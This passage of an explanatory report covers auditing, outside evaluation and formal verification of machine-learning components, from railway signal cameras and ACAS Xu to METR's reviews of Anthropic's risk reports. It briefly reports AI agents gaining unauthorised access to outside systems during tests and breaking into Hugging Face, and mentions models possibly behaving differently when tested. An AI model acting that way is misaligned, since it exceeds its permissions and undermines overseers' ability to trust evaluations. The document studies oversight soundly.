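In that example every record existed, but a real audit may fail at the first step because a version number often covers only the model's weights. If an engineer changes the image-cropping software without changing the version number, an investigator who replays the event will get the right answer and not know why the system originally got it wrong.

The audit trail can also break between the model and its data. The team may have overwritten the dataset, or deleted images to comply with privacy law. Many developers start from another company's pretrained model, and that company may not disclose its training data. A team may also have kept the final labels without the disagreements behind them, or agreed in conversation to exclude some test cases, and nobody can reconstruct the reason once the people involved have left.

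Sometimes the records exist but a search misses them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. AI agents had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An assessor should ask both what a maker's search found and how the maker knows that it covered all the relevant records.

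### Checking labels by sampling

Nobody can recheck every label in a large dataset, so examiners take samples. If a share *q* of the labels is wrong, the probability that *n* random checks include at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, an examiner who checks 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 probability of finding at least one error. An examiner who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the labels are wrong.

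The calculation assumes that the examiner will recognise a wrong label. In the railway case, an examiner who looked only at the images could have made the same mistake as the labellers.

It also gives no information about where the errors are. The 60 wrong labels were only 0.2 per cent of the total, so a random sample of 300 had a 45 per cent chance of including at least one. They made up a quarter of the low-sun images, but a sample of that size would contain only two or three low-sun images. If the examiner had sampled low-sun images separately, eleven checks against the signal log would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, but someone would first have had to think of low sun. Examiners should therefore choose their groups from the hazard analysis and past incidents, and add some that the maker did not suggest.

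### How much access an examiner needs

The argument about access comes largely from *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish what auditors can learn from a model's outputs, its internals, and the material around it.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs (black-box access) can show that a fault exists and estimate the error rate on the inputs tried. The auditor cannot rule out faults on other inputs or tell whether the maker trained the model on the test questions. In the railway case, black-box testing might have revealed that low sun causes the model to make errors.

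An auditor with access to the **internals** (white-box access) can search much more efficiently, by calculating which small changes to an image push the output towards "proceed" instead of guessing. The auditor can also study the network's internal activity, or train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary tests did not reveal. With this access, an auditor might have traced the error to the reflection in the green lens.

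**Documents, data and staff** ("outside-the-box" access) are needed to find the cause. Only they could reveal the labelling instructions and the three missing images.

Auditors therefore need access to the model to check a claim about the component's behaviour, and to the records and the people involved to check a claim about how the maker worked.

Access is also of limited use if auditors don't have enough time to examine the material. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

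### Independence

Railways have long used outside assessors. Under the 2013 EU regulation on risk assessment, the company that proposes a significant change normally appoints the assessment body and usually pays it. The body can be part of the same company, but it must show an accreditation or recognition authority that it is competent and impartial, and its assessors cannot judge their own design work. The body then reports on whether the company has managed the risks properly. If the company disagrees with part of the report, it must justify this in writing.

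An assessment paid for by the maker can still be worth something if somebody else checks the assessor and the maker cannot quietly ignore the result. Advanced AI does not yet have a system like this. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet.

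Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies' goodwill because they choose who gets access.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

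Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment (here, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) sets out eight main claims, much like a safety argument. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. The overall conclusion is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

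Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

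The internal version of the report contained examples that the public version leaves out. These examples led METR's reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who reasoned correctly from the public report alone would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Readers of the review now know that the omitted examples count against the monitoring, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of them.

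Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they changed minor wording and some points of method during Anthropic's checks, but no conclusions. Still, Anthropic could have blocked the review, which criticises its evidence, so readers of a more favourable review under such terms could not tell whether a less favourable one had existed.

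METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News reports that METR analysed internal data over about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time the redactions mattered, because they covered some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk", according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it described the important redactions.

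An assessor with more access could show the public less of its reasoning, and this will often happen because the most informative evidence tends to be the most sensitive. An assessor who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can at least say whether the redacted one is misleading. METR received drafts of both kinds for an earlier report, as it explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

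### The terms of access in late 2026

The companies and the evaluators argued over these rights that autumn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

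On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe them. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of these agreements. The terms for Apollo Research, another AI safety evaluator, are the most detailed.

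| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with desks and company computers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
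| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects whom Apollo can talk to |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing its content | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

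Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The condition protects readers from gossip, but it weakens interviews when nobody kept a record, which is when they are most useful.

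The other three agreements are narrower. METR will examine one large training run at OpenAI, less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also considers them well short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

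Anthropic doesn't yet offer its better terms to all its evaluators. Reuters describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. So "independently evaluated" can describe very different arrangements, even at one company. Anyone who cites an outside evaluation in a safety argument should state what the evaluators could see, whom they could question, who paid, and who could stop or shorten the report.

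### What retraining does to earlier evidence

After the railway audit, the maker corrects the 60 labels, adds new low-sun images and trains release 3.3. Any of the weights may have changed, so test results for release 3.2 no longer establish how the installed model behaves.

A better overall score can hide new problems. Suppose release 3.2 misread 100 of 5,000 test images and release 3.3 misreads 80. The new release may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 30 new ones, and all 30 could involve a signal that the old release always read correctly. The maker should therefore compare the two releases image by image.

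| Claim | What the maker must redo | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tests on independent images, with separate results for low sun | The safety requirement and the test procedure |
| Explainability | Tests of whether the highlighted regions reflect what the new model uses | Evidence that engineers can read the display |
| Monitorability | The confidence threshold, missed failures and false alarms | Braking distances and the fallback |
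| Auditability | Records and a trial trace for release 3.3 | Records of unchanged data and of earlier releases |
| Provability | The proof for each of the 2,000 reference images | The statement to prove, if it still fits the requirement |

The images from the incident cannot serve as independent test data once the maker has trained on them. Old test images are also unsuitable if their results guided the changes, because the team has in effect fitted the new release to them. The maker must also revisit the hazard analysis and the data specification because of the discovery about low sun, and would have to do so even without retraining.

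Reviews of large language models go out of date in the same way. METR published its November review almost four months after the date of the models it covered. Its October judgement is especially likely to go out of date because it relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and companies train each new model to be more capable.

### Is there a measure of auditability?

In 2022, Confiance.ai researchers listed auditability among notions "not fully defined yet", although the DEEL workgroup had proposed a definition in 2021. There is still no accepted measure of auditability, and the newer quality models from the Software Engineering Institute and ISO/IEC do not include one. For advanced AI, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

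Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify or refute, and because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests as described without learning whether the tests were any good. Railway assessors have this problem to a much smaller degree because they can look up whether a signal was red.

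For a component like the railway camera, an assessor can test the claim directly with a trial audit before the system enters service. Someone from outside the team picks ten requirements and ten recorded outputs at random, tries to trace each one through the records, and notes where the records run out and which answers depended on one person's memory. The maker then has a list of missing records while the people who could supply them still work there.

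## Supporting a claim of provability

An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its tests, but tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. A proof can cover every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. A claim of provability therefore has to name that set as well as the property being proved.

### What a proof establishes

Goodloe gives the general form. For a network *f*, a set *D* of inputs and a condition φ, the statement to prove is

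for every *x* in *D*, φ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds.

For a drug pump, *D* might be every combination of body weight from 40 to 150 kg and heart rate from 30 to 200 beats per minute, and φ might be that the dose stays below a fixed limit per kilogram.

Programs called verifiers try to settle such statements. A verifier answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and a "violated" answer should come with a counterexample, an input in *D* whose output breaks φ. A verifier is **sound** if its definite answers are always right, and **complete** if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Soundness matters more in a safety argument because an unsound verifier can report "holds" when a counterexample exists, while an incomplete one visibly leaves the question open.

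The property that researchers verify most often is **local robustness**. A classifier *N* is δ-locally robust at an input *x*₀ if

‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ δ implies *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀).

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single input value. If *x*₀ is an image with brightness values from 0 to 255 and δ is 1, each value can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, independently of the others. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, which allows about 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Nobody can test each image individually, but a verifier can sometimes check them all together in a second.

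*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) also counts generalization bounds as provability. These are the statistical limits that EASA asks for, and they concern only a model's average performance. When a supplier claims to have "proved" something, an assessor should ask whether the result holds for every input or only on average.

### A network small enough to check by hand

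Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. It computes

*u* = max(0, *a* − *b*), *v* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), and the output *y* = *u* + *v*.

A unit of this kind is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). It passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The safety requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.2. Tests at the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) all give exactly 1, but an input between them could give a higher value.

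The quickest way to rule that out is to work with ranges. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, *u* lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for *v*, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to establish the requirement. It treats the units as independent, although they cannot both reach 1, since *u* does so only if *b* is 0 and *v* only if *b* is 1.

A better method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. So *u* is at most (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 and *v* is at most (*a* + *b*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *b*, so *y* is at most *a* + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. Carrying bounds forward from layer to layer, as ranges or as lines, is called bound propagation.

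The result is still above 1.2, so the next step is to split the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either active (it outputs its input) or inactive (it outputs zero), and its formula is linear in each case.

| Case | Output | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* ≤ *b*, so *u* is inactive | *v* | 1 |
| *a* > *b* and *a* + *b* ≤ 1, so only *u* is active | *a* − *b* | 1 |
| *a* > *b* and *a* + *b* > 1, so both are active | 2*a* − 1 | 1 |

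The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, but three cases were enough because, when *a* ≤ *b*, the simple range for *v* already gives a maximum of 1 without splitting on *v*. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound that takes little compute, splits only where that bound is too loose, and computes again. The best tools in the 2026 verification competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run it on graphics processors.

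The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all, but nothing guarantees it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard type, called 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "*p* or *q* or *r*" becomes

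1 − max(0, 1 − *p* − *q* − *r*),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up its clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that was efficient on every network would therefore be efficient on every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and design problems. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and a particular network can be far easier.

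### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated scores for these five options in advance and stored them in a table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) cut the table to 1/180 of its original size, but it still covered 120 million situations and took over 2 GB. They estimated that older certified avionics would need something below 120 MB.

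A single network with about 600,000 parameters reproduced the table in 2.4 MB, but took 50 times as long to compute an answer. The developers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues, who verified these networks, report that each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, or 50 per layer, and that all 45 together take less than 3 MB. Julian and colleagues report 45 units per layer, perhaps for another version. With 50 units per layer, five inputs and five outputs, a network has 13,305 parameters, so 45 networks take 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter.

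Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, because simulating 1.5 million encounters could not rule out a wrong advisory in cases between the simulated ones. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds on the variables to determine which case applied to the rest.

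| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
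| Four properties of particular regions, such as "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 for each | Proved | 89 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not given |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The queries that finished took about ten days of computing in total. The last counterexample in the table exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. The disagreement had also shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to the second property came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. On reflection this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the property.

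Proving these properties does not prove that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would require combining the networks with a model of how aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later.

### When the reference fails the test

ACAS Xu is an unusually good case for proof, because engineers know how to specify collision avoidance and have lookup tables to compare the networks with. Even so, the specification is not fully settled. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) converted the tables into graphs of yes-or-no questions that give the same advice in every stored situation. They then checked Reluplex's properties against all the entries and found that several failed on the tables themselves. For example, two of the five tables sometimes advise a strong turn despite a large vertical separation.

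These failures don't necessarily contradict the proofs from 2017. Katz and colleagues stated some of the properties for a single network, while Boniol and colleagues applied them to all five tables. The first two properties also concern scores, which the graphs do not store. But as Boniol and colleagues point out, the failures don't settle whether the table or the property is the true standard of safe behaviour. If the table is the standard, a proof that a network satisfies the property may show that the network is wrong.

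They also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advice in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that the tables mark as clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that need a turn. This comparison may be too harsh, because the networks were probably trained on a different version of the tables. The tables used in the comparison hold about 90 million situations each, far more in total than the 120 million that Julian and colleagues used for training. Julian and colleagues' large network preserved 90 to 94 per cent of the turning advice in the table it was trained on. Still, a network can satisfy every property proved about it and differ from its reference on many inputs, because each property covers only part of the input space.

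The graphs need about 12 MB for all five tables and involve no approximation. They cannot yet handle several intruders at once, because that requires the scores. Even so, any team that wants to replace a known function with a learned one could check whether an exact compression would be small enough. If so, the team would not need to prove that an approximation is safe.

### How far the tools have come

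In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. Some of these originally took days or never finished. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, and better bounds account for much of the rest.

Thirteen tools took part, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 per cent). That figure depends heavily on which problems people submitted, since a deliberately simple baseline settled 46 per cent. α,β-CROWN also settled 38 of 60 image problems, some of which it had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

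The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the properties to be verified for that network allow changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models with billions of parameters, are much harder to verify. One set of problems uses two transformers that were shrunk to about 70,000 parameters each to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Another set includes larger transformers, in networks of at least 500,000 parameters, but only five inputs vary.

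Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually lowers its accuracy. The competition's most recent image networks show how large the loss is. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness.

| Image set and allowed change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
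| CIFAR-10, 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95 per cent of them correctly, but a developer who wanted proofs for changes of up to 8 steps would have to accept a network that is wrong on more than four images in ten, which few safety arguments could justify.

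The results are much better for small networks whose inputs have a clear meaning. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range, and others require it to move in the right direction when the readings shift. Seven tools settled all 62 problems.

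### When the verifier is wrong

A proof by computer can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one such result, and one new tool had 955, partly because of a late programming error. The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems, so they discover that a tool has wrongly reported "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some of the problems therefore have known answers, or counterexamples that their designers planted where ordinary searches tend to miss them.

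The result "holds" also means different things in different tools. SobolBox bases it on a sample of inputs, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The safety argument should therefore name the tool, its version and the method behind each result.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" result has no such simple check, since it may depend on millions of cases inside the verifier. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only that program.

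A proof may also fail to cover the running network because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two devices that add a network's weighted inputs in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error that built up inside Reluplex and corrected it when it passed a threshold, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness. The competition's organisers now test counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, so the verdicts are repeatable but may not hold on every device. The tool PyRAT can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

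Delseny and colleagues excluded the effects of such computations from their white paper, so a team that follows it has to deal with them separately. One way is to prove a stricter requirement than necessary. In the hand-worked network, the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.2, so the requirement still holds with any rounding error below 0.2. The team then needs evidence that the rounding error in the installed version stays within that margin.

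### Proofs about what a camera sees

Local robustness is popular among researchers partly because it is one of the few properties of a perception model that they can specify precisely. Goodloe considers the shortage of precise specifications a bigger obstacle to formal methods than the size of the networks.

A proof of local robustness shows that a network's classification stays the same for all images close to a test image, but not that the classification is correct. If the network mistakes a taxiway for a runway in one image, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake in all the neighbouring images. Even if the network gets every test image right, the proofs cover only tiny regions around those images. Once the aircraft has flown a few metres further, nearly every pixel has changed, and the new image may lie outside all of these regions.

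Engineers can choose more meaningful sets of inputs. In the earlier railway camera example, the provability claim covers overall changes in brightness of up to 20 per cent. The verifier can keep the reference image fixed and treat brightness as the only input, which is far easier than letting thousands of pixels vary separately. Such changes in brightness also happen on a railway. But the claim does not cover a shadow across half of the signal, which changes only some of the pixels.

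A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a second network. In one of the competition's problems, a generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. The steering network then receives this image. A verifier can treat the two networks as one and prove statements about steering for every position in a range, which no set of pixels could express. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce wet tarmac, the proof does not apply to a rainy day. The team therefore needs separate evidence that the generated images represent what the camera will see.

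Similar limits apply to language. Another set of problems concerns small classifiers, with only about 4,000 parameters, that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generate rewordings of a question and draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A user can still phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

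### What AI changed in 2026

During 2026, AI systems began to produce long computer-checked proofs of mathematical theorems in days. We might expect similar progress in proofs about neural networks, and the competition offers some direct evidence. Two researchers, one of them a competition organiser, had Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code write a tool called Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck came second, ahead of some tools that teams of specialists had spent years developing. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

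AI can therefore already reduce the work of building verifiers. It could also help make them sound, by writing the proof-checking programs that the organisers want or by proving that a verifier's own code is correct. It is less clear that AI can overcome the number of cases a proof must cover. A mathematician's proof often covers infinitely many cases with one idea, but a trained network's weights may have no structure that allows this. Even an excellent prover would then have to work through the cases or find better bounds.

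The more important difference is that mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem says before anyone proves it, so a checker can settle the matter. For a perception model, that agreed statement is missing. AI systems could propose properties and search for situations that break them, but someone would still have to decide what each counterexample means. For 35 of the ACAS Xu networks, the property itself turned out to be wrong. This judgement matters more when proofs are easy to produce, because a team can now collect hundreds of them without asking whether any concerns a real hazard.

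### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a programme with three parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, the programme allows an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as the verifier does more computing. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett.

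The main argument for provability is that testing cannot provide enough confidence when failure would be catastrophic. Testers can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an advanced system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Testing also relies on the world staying similar, but powerful AI is likely to change it.

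Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent. The comparison supports their call for theory, but bridge engineers have an agreed meaning of success and known laws for the forces on a bridge, and AI lacks equivalents of both.

The most serious objection is that nobody can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "causing harm" is easy to formalise. They answer that theoretical definitions exist, that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, and that a verifier could use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Using several specifications reduces the risk that one omission is fatal, but it helps less if they all omit the same thing. Experts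 had trouble even with ten properties of a system with seven inputs.

A proof is also only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. But too much caution can rule out safe systems. In the hand-worked example, the simplest bound was sound but would have rejected a safe network because it allowed for combinations that cannot occur. Similarly, a world model that allows for everything that might conceivably happen could rule out every useful system. Making the model less cautious requires evidence about the world, which has the same weakness as tests because it comes from the past. An explicit model does let an assessor read and challenge its assumptions.

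Scale is another obstacle, since even the largest network in the competition is far smaller than a large language model. The proposal deals with this obstacle better, because its guarantee applies to the whole system. Engineers can leave a large network unverified and prove something about a simpler part that limits what the network can do. AI's new ability to write proofs helps most with this kind of design, since the simpler part can be a conventional program with a precise specification. On the branch line, engineers could prove that, whatever the network does, the brake control stops the train before any signal for which it has received no "proceed" report, provided the map and the assumed braking distance are right. The proof would not prevent an accident if the network reported "proceed" at a red signal, so the argument would still need evidence about how often that happens.

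## Setting numerical targets without letting them replace the claim

The question of how often the network on the branch line reports "proceed" at a red signal needs a numerical answer. Once the team can measure this, it can set a numerical target, a threshold that the measure must reach before anyone accepts the claim. Developers then know what to aim for, and assessors know what to check. But the number is usually a proxy measure, a quantity measured in place of the property people care about, so a component can reach the target without having the property.

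### Turning properties into scores

The most developed scoring scheme comes from Confiance.ai, the French research programme. Mattioli and colleagues and Awadid and colleagues describe the same four steps:

1. The team arranges the attributes in a tree. Overall trustworthiness is at the root, broad attributes such as robustness branch off it, and the leaves are attributes narrow enough to assess directly.
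2. It chooses an indicator for each leaf, such as an error rate or the share of missing entries in a dataset.
3. It converts every indicator to a scale from 0, where the property is completely absent, to 1, where it is fully satisfied. Otherwise nobody could combine seconds with percentages.
4. It combines the scores, level by level, into one for the whole system.

Converting the indicators takes more judgement than the result suggests. For example, the scheme can score how up to date a piece of data is as

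[max(0, 1 − age / shelf life)]ˢ,

where experts choose both the shelf life and the exponent *s*. If a railway's map data are six months old and the experts give them a shelf life of a year, the score is 0.71 with *s* = 0.5, 0.50 with *s* = 1 and 0.25 with *s* = 2. A threshold of 0.60 would accept or reject the same map depending on the exponent.

Mattioli and colleagues accept that trustworthiness cannot be "measured" in the strict sense, which means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a ruler does with length. Some attributes, such as usability and interpretability, depend on human judgement. They call explainability a qualitative attribute and find no unified method or scale for evaluating it. In 2023 they described the last step, combining the scores, as work in progress.

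Awadid and colleagues suggest assessing the usefulness of explanations by asking users whether an explanation would improve their performance. The answers are easy to turn into a score, but participants in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment rated their own understanding highly while missing most of the AI's errors.

### When one score makes up for another

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a team gives four properties equal weight and accepts any component with an overall score of at least 0.70.

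| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.90 |
| Monitorability | 0.20 |
| Auditability | 0.95 |
| Provability | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **0.75** |

The component passes, but its monitor is nearly useless if a score of 0.20 means that it catches one dangerous failure in five. The component would still pass if the team removed the monitor, which would lower the average to exactly 0.70. For the original component to fail, monitorability would need about a third of the total weight.

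A weighted sum suits decisions where a strength can make up for a weakness, such as choosing a car that is cheap but slow. On the branch line, the monitor stops the train after a doubtful reading, so excellent records cannot make up for a weak monitor.

Mattioli and colleagues object to the weighted sum because it assumes that the attributes are independent. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of attributes. With the scores in ascending order, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, it is

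C = x₁ + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) μ(Aᵢ), with the sum running from *i* = 2 to *n*.

Here Aᵢ is the set of attributes from the *i*-th lowest score upwards. The weight μ(Aᵢ), between 0 and 1, is the score the team would give a component that had those attributes perfectly and the others not at all.

In the example, all four properties reach at least 0.20, three reach at least 0.90, and two reach 0.95. Suppose the team decides that a component with every property except monitorability should score only 0.3, and one with only auditability and provability should score 0.2. The result is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.42, and the component fails. With weights of 0.75 and 0.5 instead, the result is 0.75, the same as the average.

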